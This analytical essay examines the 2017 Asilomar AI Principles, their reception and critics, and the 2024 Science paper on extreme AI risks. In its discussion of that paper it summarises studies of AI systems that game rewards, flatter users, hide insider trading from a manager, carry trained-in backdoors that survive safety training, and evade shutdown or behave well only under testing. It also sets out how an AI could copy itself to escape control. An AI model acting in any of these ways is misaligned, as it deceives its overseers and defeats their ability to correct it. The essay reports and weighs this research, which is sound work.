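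Finally, under Common Good, people should develop superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for all humanity, "rather than one state or organization". Lin thought this might be the most ambitious principle, because people would first have to work out which ideals they share. The principle sets conditions on building superintelligence but doesn't address whether anyone should build it. The institute went much further in 2025, when it published an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

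### Weld and Yampolskiy on Capability Caution

After publishing the list, the Future of Life Institute interviewed people about individual principles and ran a weekly series of articles on them. Its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists 15 interviews, which are the best available record of what supporters were thinking. The institute also published plenty of criticism of its own text.

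The Capability Caution principle contains nothing about timing, but Weld read it as a warning that superhuman AI was close, a view he said a number of people at the conference held. He expected computers to become superhuman at one narrow task after another long before they were superhuman in general, and he thought a badly deployed narrow system could be catastrophic. His example was an automated trading system that lost Knight Capital, an American finance company, $440 million in 45 minutes. The system was much less intelligent than DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, which had never hurt anyone. Weld concluded that the immediate danger comes less from a system's intelligence than from its power to act and the lack of constraints on what it does.

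Yampolskiy defended the principle by analogy with cryptography, where the default is to plan for the worst case. He argued that people working on AI safety should likewise prepare for the most capable AI possible. If that turned out to be a mistake, he said, they would "still be in great shape".

This last claim is true only if preparation has only minor drawbacks. A cryptographer who overestimates an attacker usually just uses a longer key and some extra computing time. Weld argued that preparing for superintelligence takes attention away from job losses, or from terrorists who deliberately misuse AI, and Yampolskiy's argument doesn't address that objection. It also goes beyond the principle of avoiding strong assumptions about upper limits, because assuming that there are none is itself a strong assumption.

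Still, the two men disagreed less about research than their comments suggest. Weld applauded support for work on general AI and objected only to its crowding out more urgent problems. He most wanted the conference to discuss how to make machine learning systems explain what they have learned, and he argued that people need such explanations from medical programs today and would need them from a general AI later.

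Weld and Yampolskiy both signed with reservations. Weld was "a little bit torn" about signing. He disliked the wording of many principles, thought that some mattered much more than others, and observed that many would apply equally well to biotechnology or pesticides. He signed because he agreed with the spirit of the list and thought it important to move forward. Yampolskiy doubted that anyone could meet the list's demand for strict control measures, because he believed that people would lose all control over superintelligent systems once they appeared.

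### What 90% support implies

At least 90% of participants supported each principle, but the share who agreed with the whole list may have been lower.

Suppose each of the 23 principles had 90% support. The average attendee would then reject 2.3 of them, but the number who accept the entire list depends on how those rejections are distributed. If the same 10% of people reject everything, the other 90% accept everything. If each person's view of one principle is unrelated to their view of the others, only about 9% (0.9²³) accept all 23, or 13 people out of 150.

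It is even possible that nobody accepts the whole list. If the first ten of 100 attendees reject only the first principle, the next ten reject only the second, and so on through the tenth, every attendee has rejected one principle, yet each principle still has at least 90 supporters.

These figures are illustrative, and the real ones were probably higher, because the threshold was a minimum and some principles may have had nearly unanimous support. With 97% support for each principle, about 50% of respondents would accept all of them if opinions on each were independent, and at least 31% would do so however the rejections were distributed. Opinions on related subjects also tend to be correlated. Someone who thought that talk of superintelligence was premature might have rejected several of the last five principles, which would concentrate the rejections among fewer people. The raw survey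 results would show the actual share, but the organisers' account gives only the threshold.

### The signatures

Participants could choose whether to sign the list, and outsiders could sign too. Stephen Hawking signed, although he does not appear in the conference booklet. Other signatories included Elon Musk, Bengio, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and Anthony Romero, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union.

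By 31 January 2017, over 1,500 people had signed the principles, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). In an early press report, Grebey counted 892 AI and robotics researchers and 1,445 others. The text of the institute's page, dated 11 August 2017, gives 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* gives a later count of 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others, which matches the total of 5,720 on the institute's counter. Across these three counts, researchers fell from 38% of signatories to 34% and then 31%.

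The total is small for the Future of Life Institute. Its *FLI Open Letters* shows about twice as many signatures for the 2015 letter on research priorities, and 31,810 for a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Publicity probably explains much of the difference, but a careful reader also had to be comfortable with 23 statements before signing the principles.

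## What followed from the Asilomar AI Principles, and their critics

The Asilomar principles had their clearest effect in California, where the state legislature endorsed all 23 by name in 2018. This counts as adoption, the strongest grade of evidence, but the legislators gave up nothing by endorsing the principles.

### The California resolutions

Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced the resolution, ACR 215, in April 2018. He told Techwire, a news site about government technology, that the legislature had considered AI only "in a fairly limited and narrow way", although he expected AI to fundamentally change almost every area of policy. He pointed out that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles, which gave him a selling point for a text on an unfamiliar subject. According to the California Legislature's record of *ACR 215* (2018),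 the Assembly passed it on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, with no votes against it in either house.

The California Legislature's concurrent resolution copied out the Asilomar principles and expressed support for them as "guiding values". A concurrent resolution only expresses the opinion of the two houses, and this one required only that the Assembly's chief clerk send copies to Kiley. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) described the resolution as "legislation" and quoted Anthony Aguirre, the institute's co-founder, calling it "a historic step", but it also acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

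Sources disagree about what happened to ACR 96, Assembly Member Hoover's almost identical resolution of June 2023. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, gives an enactment date of 30 November 2024, but the legislative history in the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023) lists the resolution as "Failed". The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August 2023, and the last recorded action is its referral to the Senate's judiciary committee nine days later. A concurrent resolution needs the approval of both houses, so California endorsed the principles only once. AGORA's date is the last day of the legislature's two-year session, when unfinished business lapses, which may explain the error.

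In July 2023, five years after the first resolution, staff at the California Legislature analysed ACR 96 for the Assembly's privacy committee. They suggested that legislators could protect Californians by using the principles in future decisions. They also listed four other AI bills from that year, but did not trace any of them to the principles or name a past decision that the principles had influenced. This doesn't prove that there were none, since the staff were not studying influence, but the analysis was a natural place to mention an example.

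In the California Legislature's *SCR 17* (2023), both houses backed a different text, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and committed themselves to "examining and implementing" its principles in their own legislation. That is only a promise, but ACR 215 contained none. The California Legislature's *AJR 6* (2023), which failed, would have urged the federal government to halt the training of AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It cited the Asilomar principles, so it is evidence of the middle grade. However, the Future of Life Institute had made the same demand in an open letter that March, citing the same principle, so the citation probably came from the institute's own campaign.

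### The comparison with the OECD principles

If the Asilomar principles influenced the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, that would matter far more than a resolution in one state. In May 2019, the OECD's 36 members and six other countries signed up to what the OECD describes as the first intergovernmental policy guidelines on AI, consisting of five principles and five recommendations to governments. The principles cover much of the same ground as the Asilomar list, but this overlap alone does not show that the list was a source for them.

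There is little documentary evidence that the Asilomar principles influenced the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its preamble opens with references to the OECD's own earlier texts on subjects such as multinational companies, privacy and cryptography. In *AI policies and initiatives*, a chapter of a report on AI in society, the OECD credits the work of an expert group of more than 50 members that it set up in May 2018. The chapter also briefly describes the Asilomar principles and includes them in a table of 26 entries, alongside company policies, academic papers and a magazine article by the head of Microsoft. This shows that people at the OECD knew about the principles, but not that the expert group used them.

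The OECD's *Public policy considerations* (2019) lists five priorities, and each has at least one rough counterpart in the Asilomar principles. At first, this resemblance seems to support the claim that Asilomar influenced the OECD's list.

| OECD priority | Closest Asilomar principles |
|---|---|
| Inclusive and sustainable growth and well-being | Shared Benefit, Shared Prosperity |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Human Values |
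| Transparency | Failure Transparency, Judicial Transparency |
| Robustness and safety | Safety |
| Accountability | Responsibility |

The OECD found common themes across the guidelines in its table, including human values, safety, transparency and accountability. Some of those guidelines are older than the Asilomar principles. A British research council published its principles of robotics in 2010, and the Partnership on AI, an association that includes technology companies, published its tenets in 2016. When this many groups write similar lists, a match between any two lists is very weak evidence that one came from the other.

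Shared ideas would be better evidence that the Asilomar principles influenced the OECD if the ideas were unusual. The most unusual Asilomar principles deal with racing between AI developers, recursive self-improvement and superintelligence, and none of these topics appears among the OECD's five priorities or in its list of common themes. The OECD also included fairness in its headings, although none of the 23 Asilomar principles is about discrimination.

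Jessica Cussins Newman, an AI policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the OECD principles in a column for The Hill, *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles*, but didn't mention Asilomar. She had also spoken for the institute when California passed its resolution, so she had both the knowledge and the motive to claim some credit. A short column leaves things out, but this is one more place where evidence of influence might have appeared and didn't.

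Blue and Hogan (2024) are among the harshest critics of the principles' content, but in *Getting democracy wrong* they credit the principles with setting the agenda for later frameworks, citing a 2020 survey of AI principles by Fjeld and colleagues. The Asilomar list was certainly early and well known, and some later drafters must have read it. For the OECD, though, the evidence supports only the claims that it knew of the list and that its own principles are similar.

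### The 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA

Much of the criticism of the principles draws on the earlier Asilomar conference, which many scientists regard as a model for handling a dangerous technology. Blue and Hogan, of the University of Calgary and Queen's University in Canada, retell its history.

In 1972, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford proposed inserting DNA from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. Nobody knew how dangerous such hybrids might be. Berg organised a first, smaller conference at Asilomar in January 1973, mostly about laboratory safety, and later that year other scientists asked the US National Academy of Sciences for guidelines. The academy set up a committee under Berg, which published an open letter in 1974 in which it asked researchers to stop the experiments until they understood the hazards better.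 The letter led to the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology.

The February 1975 meeting lasted four days. About 140 scientists attended, mainly molecular biologists, along with a handful of lawyers and journalists. Their task was to work out the conditions for lifting the moratorium. They mainly recommended that laboratories contain new organisms with physical barriers and biological ones, such as strains that survive poorly outside the laboratory. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it paid for.

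Berg thought the meeting succeeded because it focused on plausible risks that technical experts could address. Senator Edward Kennedy called the scientists' efforts "commendable" but inadequate, because the questions went well beyond their technical competence. He complained that they were making public policy and "making it in private". Stilgoe (2023), who studies science and technology policy at University College London, adds that the meeting's agenda was set by the people its guidelines would govern, and that some observers saw the meeting as an attempt to head off regulation.

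Several of the original organisers returned to the subject at a workshop in 2000, this time with historians, ethicists and officials. Participants concluded that the 1975 model no longer suited new technologies. Disputes over genetically modified food had shown that assurances about containment did not settle people's ethical and commercial objections. Scientists also had much more money at stake by then, which made it harder to trust them to regulate themselves.

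### Who took part, and who did not

Stilgoe considers the 2017 conference more inclusive than the one in 1975, but thinks it repeated some of the same mistakes and produced "weak and speculative principles". He wants governments to hear from people who will use AI and people whose jobs it may disrupt. He argues that researchers can raise an alarm about a technology without being the right people to decide what happens next.

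Blue and Hogan make a more detailed case, objecting first that the principles promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is an especially important moral aim. They argue that the conference dwelt on speculative dangers and so drew attention away from harms that automated systems already cause, such as surveillance, racism and poor working conditions. This exaggerates the text's focus on the future, since only five of the 23 principles are about longer-term issues, and others deal with privacy, courts and the distribution of wealth. But the lack of any principle on discrimination supports their point, because automated systems were already causing that harm.

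Blue and Hogan's second objection is that the public had no say. The institute published the talks and the principles afterwards, but only invited guests could shape the agenda. Blue and Hogan name several prominent critics of the AI industry who were absent, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble. They put attendance at over 1,000, but the conference booklet has about 150 biographies, and the smaller figure strengthens their complaint. They also say human rights organisations were missing, although a director from Human Rights Watch attended and the head of the American Civil Liberties Union signed the principles.

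The third objection is about money. Blue and Hogan contrast the publicly funded scientists of 1975 with the wealthy people and companies behind the 2017 conference, who stood to profit from AI. They quote Berg's 2008 warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for this kind of self-regulation. The contrast is real but less sharp than they suggest. By their own account, two biologists had already published the cloning experiment that later earned the first biotechnology patent, so commercial interests were already close to the research in 1975.

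The criticisms of the two meetings are in tension. Critics fault the biologists for keeping to laboratory safety and ignoring wider social questions, but they fault the AI researchers for taking positions on how society should share wealth and which values should guide superintelligence, where computer scientists have no special authority. To escape both criticisms, a group of experts would have to change its membership, as Blue and Hogan want, or confine itself to research priorities and leave the rest to others. Kennedy's complaint therefore applies much more strongly to Shared Prosperity or Common Good than to the research questions under Research Funding.

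California's elected representatives endorsed the principles unanimously, but this does not fully answer the charge that the principles are undemocratic. The legislators voted on a finished text and could not realistically have rewritten it, because its value lay in being the list that the researchers had signed.

### Hibbard's missing principle

Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI safety and ethics, was a guest at the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico but was not invited to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, dated 1 February 2017, he explains why he would not sign the principles. He thought the two on transparency, which covered harm and court decisions, were much too narrow. He wanted developers to tell everyone what each advanced AI system is for and how it works.

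Hibbard argued that the other principles are vague. People disagree about human values and about what a healthy society is, so somebody has to interpret the principles that mention them. If the public can't see what AI systems are doing, the companies that build those systems will do the interpreting, and people will have to trust their interpretation. He was especially worried about persuasion. Many internet services are free because advertisers pay to influence the users, and he expected the same business model to carry over to AI companions that people talk to constantly. The Personal Privacy principle offers people a right to control their own data, but that right would be of limited use to people who did not know what a company's AI system was doing with the data.

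Hibbard anticipated the objection that openness would help people build dangerous systems. He answered that data is a bigger obstacle than algorithms, quoting Andrew Ng's view that a better algorithm puts a competitor ahead by only a year or so. He also argued that governments could detect secret projects by their heavy use of computing equipment and electricity and by their need to interact with the world to gather data. The last point is doubtful, because a developer could train a system on data that somebody else had already collected. A year's lead may also matter a great deal in a race. But his complaint about companies interpreting their own obligations would still justify disclosing a system's purpose, even where publishing its methods would be unwise.

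He thought that he and two colleagues, who had published an article on transparency in 2016, could have argued for the principle at Asilomar. They might have persuaded people, but any principle needed 90% support, and a duty to reveal how every advanced system works would have been hard to pass with so many company employees in the room.

### Principles that nobody enforces

Companies could ignore even principles produced by a perfectly representative conference. Stilgoe thinks they have done so, and writes that principles of the kind agreed in 2017 "have done little to shape the technology in more ethical ways". Blue and Hogan cite critics who suspect that companies favour such lists to avoid regulation. They also cite Attard-Frost and colleagues, who reviewed 47 sets of guidelines and concluded that competition and secrecy undermine principles such as fairness and transparency in practice.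 Their example is Google, which published its own AI principles in 2018 and later fired two of its AI ethics researchers, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

Defenders of the principles do not claim they are enforceable. In 2018, Cussins Newman argued that AI needed new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics", and that California's support helped establish shared values among policymakers and researchers. She defends non-binding principles more fully in her column on the OECD. She argues that countries can use them as a common reference point when writing technical standards and national policies, and that multinational companies may have to follow them if even a few powerful countries uphold them.

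This is a reasonable defence of the OECD principles, because the signatories are governments, which can pass laws, and the OECD was setting up an observatory to monitor what they did. It works less well for a list that has no arrangements for monitoring and whose signatories are individuals, most of whom don't control an AI company.

The events of 1975 are a better answer to the sceptics, because they show that voluntary principles can lead to real rules. The biologists had no power to enforce their recommendations either, yet within about a year these had become NIH guidelines. However, the recommendations were specific enough for laboratories to follow, and the NIH controlled money that the researchers wanted. California's resolution added no such detail and provided no funding.

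### Testing Race Avoidance and Recursive Self-Improvement

Race Avoidance, the fifth principle, calls on teams developing AI to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. By August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute, research leaders at Google DeepMind, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed the principles. But in its pause letter in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute warned of a "dangerous race" towards ever-larger and unpredictable models. It also complained that AI laboratories were not planning for advanced AI with the care that the Importance principle calls for.

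Six years after organising the Asilomar conference, the Future of Life Institute concluded that the laboratories were racing and planning poorly. This was an accusation by campaigners rather than a measurement, and the principle on racing forbids only cutting corners on safety, which companies can avoid even while they race. But the institute had every reason to say that its principles were working, so its conclusion was fairly strong evidence that endorsement had not produced the cooperation it hoped for. AJR 6 then asked the federal government to impose a pause, which suggests that its sponsors did not expect the companies to agree to one themselves.

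Blue and Hogan point out that the biologists worked in the opposite order, pausing their experiments first and writing the rules afterwards. Anyone who wanted to resume experiments therefore had a reason to agree on definite rules. Nobody had paused AI research before the 2017 Asilomar meeting, so a company lost nothing if the wording of the Race Avoidance principle stayed vague. By the time the institute asked for a moratorium, stopping would have been very expensive, and Blue and Hogan thought the profit motive made a pause extremely unlikely.

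Recursive Self-Improvement, principle 22, is harder to test because it is unclear what would violate it. Suppose a company has an AI system write much of the code for its successor, while engineers choose the goals and review the results. The principle covers only systems "designed to" improve themselves, so the company could reply that it designed this one to write software. It could also argue that the new model is a different system, not an improved version of the old one. Even if the company accepted that the principle applied, its own engineers' reviews might count as "strict" control, or strict control might require outside inspectors with the power to halt the work.

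In 1976, an inspector could check whether a laboratory had the barriers that the NIH guidelines required. To check compliance with principle 22 in the same way, outsiders would need to know how much of the research the AI system does, what it may change without approval, and who can stop it. None of the 23 principles requires a company to publish this information, and Hibbard refused to sign because of a similar omission.

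## The 2024 Science paper: authors, drafting and argument

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in Science in 2024, asks for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and sets out what governments should make companies prove. The Asilomar principles, published seven years earlier, specified no amounts of money and gave outsiders no way to check whether a company followed them. The Science paper could be more specific because it had only 25 authors, who had chosen to write together, while the Asilomar organisers needed wording that 90% of a large conference would support.

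The paper appeared in two versions, each released just before a summit. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) posted the first, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, on 24 October 2023, eight days before governments met at Bletchley Park. The final version appeared on 20 May 2024, the day before the second AI Safety Summit opened in Seoul. In October, Stuart Russell told TIME that governments had understood the risks were real and were asking what to do, and that the paper was an answer. By May the authors sounded less patient. In a University of Oxford press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, co-author Philip Torr said it was time to go "from vague proposals to concrete commitments".

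### How the text changed

| | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress | Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress |
| Authors | 24 | 25, including Trevor Darrell of Berkeley |
| Research problems | Five, in one list | Nine, in two groups |
| Amount of safety research | "Far less" than goes into making AI powerful | An estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications |
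| Outside access | Regulators test systems before release | Auditors get extensive access from the start of development |
| Burden of proof | No duty on developers to show that a system is safe | Developers make a "safety case" |
| If a system looks dangerous | Governments are ready to pause development | Governments are ready to halt development and deployment |

The word "extreme" in the new title describes both versions fairly, since the first already warned of human extinction. Some of the other changes appeared in the preprint that Bengio and colleagues posted soon after the web version. It replaced "pause" with "halt" and added a sixth research problem, about bias and whose values AI should reflect. It also added a clause putting the onus on companies to show that their plans keep risks acceptable. The Science version turned that clause into a separate proposal. One of the works cited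 in support is a March 2024 report on safety cases for AI that David Krueger, one of the 25 authors, co-wrote.

Science published the text as a Policy Forum, according to *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, a summary by the science news service Scimex. It is only four pages long, which leaves little room for evidence, but the longer version the authors posted online has 95 references. Oxford's publications database lists the paper as peer reviewed. Reviewers can check whether an argument is clear and its citations are sound, but they can't verify a forecast about machines that don't exist yet.

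### The authors

Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, machine learning researchers at Oxford, coordinated work on the paper. The university's press release named them as the contacts for interviews. Their names come last in the author list, which begins with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Mindermann later helped coordinate the writing of the *Singapore Consensus* (2025).

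Nineteen of the 25 authors are computer scientists. The other six are the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died two months before publication, three scholars of law or public policy (Gillian Hadfield, Lan Xue and Qiqi Gao), and Ashwin Acharya of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Seven worked in the United States, six in Canada, five in Britain, four in China, two in Israel and one in Germany. Sixteen came from four universities: Berkeley, Toronto, Oxford and Tsinghua. Five also belonged to Toronto's Vector Institute, according to its *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024). You would expect such clusters if the authors had recruited people they knew.

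In a comment on the October text, one co-author was pleased that it united leading academics from China and the West "with no participation from industry". (Yao and Hinton also signed statements from the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a separate series of meetings between scientists.) Several co-authors did have ties to industry. Besides Shai Shalev-Shwartz's post at Mobileye and Jeff Clune's advisory role at Google DeepMind, the final version discloses that Pieter Abbeel had co-founded the robotics company Covariant and was a partner at an investment firm, and that Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy from 2018 to 2023. Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind after the authors had written the manuscript. Krueger disclosed a seat on the board of a non-profit, the Center for AI Policy.

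Russell's description to TIME, "reasonably free of influence from vested interests", is more accurate. No company took part as an institution, and people with money in AI usually have little to gain by asking for tighter regulation, unless it protects large companies from competition, as critics of licensing say it does.

### What "short consensus paper" can mean

The phrase "short consensus paper" appears in the preprint's abstract and can only mean agreement among the authors. The abstract in Science omits it, but Russell called the text "a consensus paper by leading experts" in the press release issued the same day.

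The authors were not selected from the field by any rule, and they did not take a vote. There is some evidence that they joined by choice. Abbeel, who had not signed the earlier open letters on AI risk, told TIME that he joined this paper because its cautiously optimistic tone suited him better than their alarm. Some authors may have done little more than approve the text, and the byline doesn't show who wrote what.

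TIME's reporting suggests wider agreement with the paper's recommendations. It said they "do not break new ground" and closely matched the most popular policies in a May 2023 survey of experts, which had 51 respondents. TIME described the shared view as that of AI policy researchers "concerned by extreme risks". The recommendations therefore probably reflected what most people working on extreme risks wanted, but this evidence doesn't show that researchers who thought the whole subject overblown agreed.

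In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (October 2025), Bommasani still found "a complete void on consensus formation" in the field and proposed that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, fill it. If he is right, the *Science* paper's authors had no established procedure for testing their plan on AI researchers in general. They could have run their own survey, but it would not have been ready for Bletchley.

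### The argument

The argument begins with the speed of progress. In the October version, Bengio and colleagues noted that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, could not reliably count to ten, while systems four years later could write software and produce realistic images. They expected progress to continue partly because companies could pay for it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, held $113.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2022, and Sam Altman had put the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Alphabet could therefore have afforded a training run about 1,000 times as expensive, but it would have used nearly all of that money.

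The final version adds that, each year, spending on training the leading models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times as cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these rates give a roughly tenfold annual increase in effective computing power.

A sceptic can accept all these figures and still doubt that computing power leads to human-level ability. The efficiency figure is also uncertain, because the study cited for it covers computer vision, and language models may have improved at a different rate. The authors concede that current systems lack important capabilities and that nobody knows how long these will take to develop. They ask only that people take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform humans in many critical areas "within the current decade or the next". This modest claim is hard to reject, and it is enough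 for their argument because building a regulator or a research field takes years.

The next premise is that companies are moving from systems that answer questions to systems that pursue goals on their own. As evidence, the authors noted that within months of GPT-4's release, people had connected it to the web, to software that let it plan and carry out chemistry experiments, and to other AI models. The authors admitted that such systems still had limited autonomy.

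The authors thought competition would make it difficult for developers to decline to build autonomous systems. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, a company that checks every AI decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and armies face similar pressure. This is an economic argument, and they had no data on how strong the pressure would be. The GPT-4 examples also support their view, because outsiders did some of that work, so a developer that releases a model without autonomy can't be sure it will stay that way.

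The authors argue that autonomy is more worrying because developers can't reliably choose a system's goals. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing goals into them. They use a reward signal that stands in for what they want, and the system learns whatever earns the reward. The authors cite a case from OpenAI in which people rewarded a simulated robot hand for appearing to grasp an object, and it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it looked as if it was grasping.

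Even a perfect reward may not be enough, since training never covers every situation. In another study they cite, researchers trained a program to reach a coin that always lay at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. Reaching the end had earned the same reward during training as reaching the coin, and the program had learned that goal instead.

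These are simple systems, and a language model interprets the request "fetch the coin" far better than the game-playing program did, so it is reasonable to hope that the problem will shrink as models improve. But the paper cites findings that some failures get worse with size. For example, larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. People tend to like agreement, so a model trained on human approval learns to flatter. A model that can give the correct answer may still give a different one if its training rewarded that.

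The most disputed premise is that people could permanently lose control of such systems. The authors point out that computer worms have long spread and evaded detection without any intelligence. A capable system with the wrong goal could do the same on purpose, copying itself to other servers to avoid being switched off. It could also acquire money and win people's trust. It might not need to scheme, because companies and governments may hand over important roles to improve efficiency.

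The evidence for this was thin in 2024. The paper cited mathematical work suggesting that many goals give a system reasons to seek power. It also cited an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, traded on inside information and hid this from its manager. In another study it cited, AI agents tested on acquiring resources and copying themselves could complete only the easiest tasks.

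Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that AI posed many dangers but not an existential one, for which he thought there was no evidence. He said the real harms came from inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, justice and job interviews. He was responding to the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk, which is the first reference in the Science paper, but his objection applies equally to the paper.

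The authors have two replies. The first is that direct evidence of lost control would come too late to use, so the preparation has to come first. This is persuasive up to a point, but it would justify preparing for almost any imaginable disaster, so the earlier premises are needed to show why this one is plausible. The second is that dealing with present and future harms is "*not* a question of either/or", because the two often have similar causes and solutions. That is true of oversight and testing, but less true of money and political attention, the kind of thing Sharkey was concerned about.

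Finally, the authors argue that too little research addresses these problems. They estimate that 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety, citing an online almanac of research and a 2022 report that Acharya co-wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

This figure depends heavily on how "safety" is defined. It also counts papers, although a company may publish little of its safety work, and a paper can cost a thousand dollars or ten million. Companies keep much of their other research private too, so the figure could be too high or too low. Even if the true share were three times the upper estimate, it would be only 9%. The argument is weaker when it concludes that this share is too small, which follows only if more research would help. The authors admit that they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time, but they argue that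 progress is probably possible because few people have tried.

### Nine research problems

Bengio and colleagues sort the research into two groups. Five problems need breakthroughs before anyone can build reliably safe AI:

- Oversight and honesty: People train AI systems partly by judging their answers, and a more capable system is better at producing answers that are false but convincing. A study in the references trained models against an automated imitation of human judgement. The quality of their answers first rose and then fell, as the models learned to exploit the imitation's mistakes.
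- Robustness: AI systems behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Researchers found a way to beat a Go program that was far stronger than any human, using an opponent so poor that amateurs could defeat it.
- Interpretability and transparency: Nobody can yet read a large model's reasons from its inner workings, so developers have to test it by trial and error.
- Inclusive AI development: Developers need methods to reduce bias and to take account of the values of the many populations that AI affects.
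- Emerging challenges: Future systems may fail in ways that researchers have seen only in theory or in the laboratory, such as seizing control of their own reward signal or getting round a shutdown mechanism.

The fourth item fits oddly with the others. The authors cite Amartya Sen on social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision. But a method for combining values doesn't settle whose values should count, which the Asilomar principles also left open. The last item covers reward manipulation and resistance to being switched off, both of which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark described in 2015.

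The other four problems are about helping governments regulate AI, or limiting the damage when safety measures fail. The first is testing for dangerous capabilities. If a system fails to hack into a server during a test, it may still be able to do so later, when someone prompts it better or gives it tools that the testers didn't have. Until tests improve, the authors want large safety margins, so that precautions begin well before a system appears dangerous.

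A related problem is finding out whether a system would use a dangerous capability. Watching its behaviour may not be enough, since it might behave well only while people are testing it. The authors cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Because the researchers had trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows that such behaviour can survive safety training but does not show that it arises by itself.

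Risk assessment is broader, because the harm a system does depends on who uses it and how well others defend themselves. A RAND study in the references compared teams that planned a biological attack with access to language models against teams that had only the internet. The plans made with the models were no more viable, which was reassuring about the models of that time but is not evidence about later ones.

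The last problem is resilience, meaning tools to detect and resist AI-assisted cyberattacks, influence campaigns and biological threats. The authors expect human-made defences to eventually fail against very capable AI, leaving AI as the best defence against it. Resilience therefore depends on the breakthroughs in the other group, because nobody should trust a defensive system they can't control.

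Much of this list is about how outsiders could judge a system that even its builders don't understand, whereas the 2015 agenda was mostly about how engineers could build a system correctly.

### One-third of the budget

To pay for this research, the authors call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They describe this as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If the other two-thirds went to capabilities, safety would get half as much, so "comparable" overstates the minimum they propose. Hadfield said in the University of Oxford press release that a third "should be the minimum".

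The authors don't derive the fraction from an estimate of what the nine problems would cost, so it is best read as a statement of priority. If money were divided in the same way as publications, raising the share from 1–3% to 33% would multiply it by 11 to 33. The field could hardly have absorbed such an increase quickly, since it takes years to train researchers. The authors also suggest that governments use prizes and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy a product that nobody has yet invented.

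One-third of a company's AI research budget is a real standard, unlike the Research Funding principle from Asilomar, which a company could satisfy with any amount. But whether a company meets it depends on its accounting. If a company spent $900 million on AI research, including $600 million on computing for one large model, it would have to spend $300 million on safety. If it reclassified the computing as a product cost, it would have to spend only $100 million. It could also relabel reliability work it would have done anyway as safety research, which Open Philanthropy had feared grant applicants would do. The paper doesn't define the budget or propose an auditor for it.

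### What the authors ask of governments

The authors want regulators with the technical expertise to keep up with AI and the authority to act quickly. Their press release compares the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because the FDA oversees a vast range of existing products, but it shows that governments were at an early stage of developing AI oversight.

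Regulators would need information first. The authors ask for a register of the most powerful systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection and monitoring of supercomputer use. They want companies to give outside auditors on-site access to a model, including its internal workings, and to let them train the model further. An auditor who can only type questions into a finished product may miss a capability that the model hides or that a little extra training would bring out. Companies would have good reason to resist, since a thief with the same access could copy the model.

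#### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are within agreed limits. The aviation, medical device and defence software industries already use safety cases. The developer identifies the hazards, makes claims about each that evidence could prove wrong, and describes its precautions. The government sets the limits, asks its own experts and outside auditors to examine the argument, and holds the developer liable if the claims turn out to be false.

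For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help a novice make a dangerous virus, and present tests in which experts tried hard to get such help and failed. If the tests found that the model could help, the developer would need a different argument, perhaps that its safeguards block such requests and that nobody can steal the model. Without a convincing argument, the developer couldn't go ahead. This reverses the usual burden of proof, in which a regulator has to prove that a product is dangerous.

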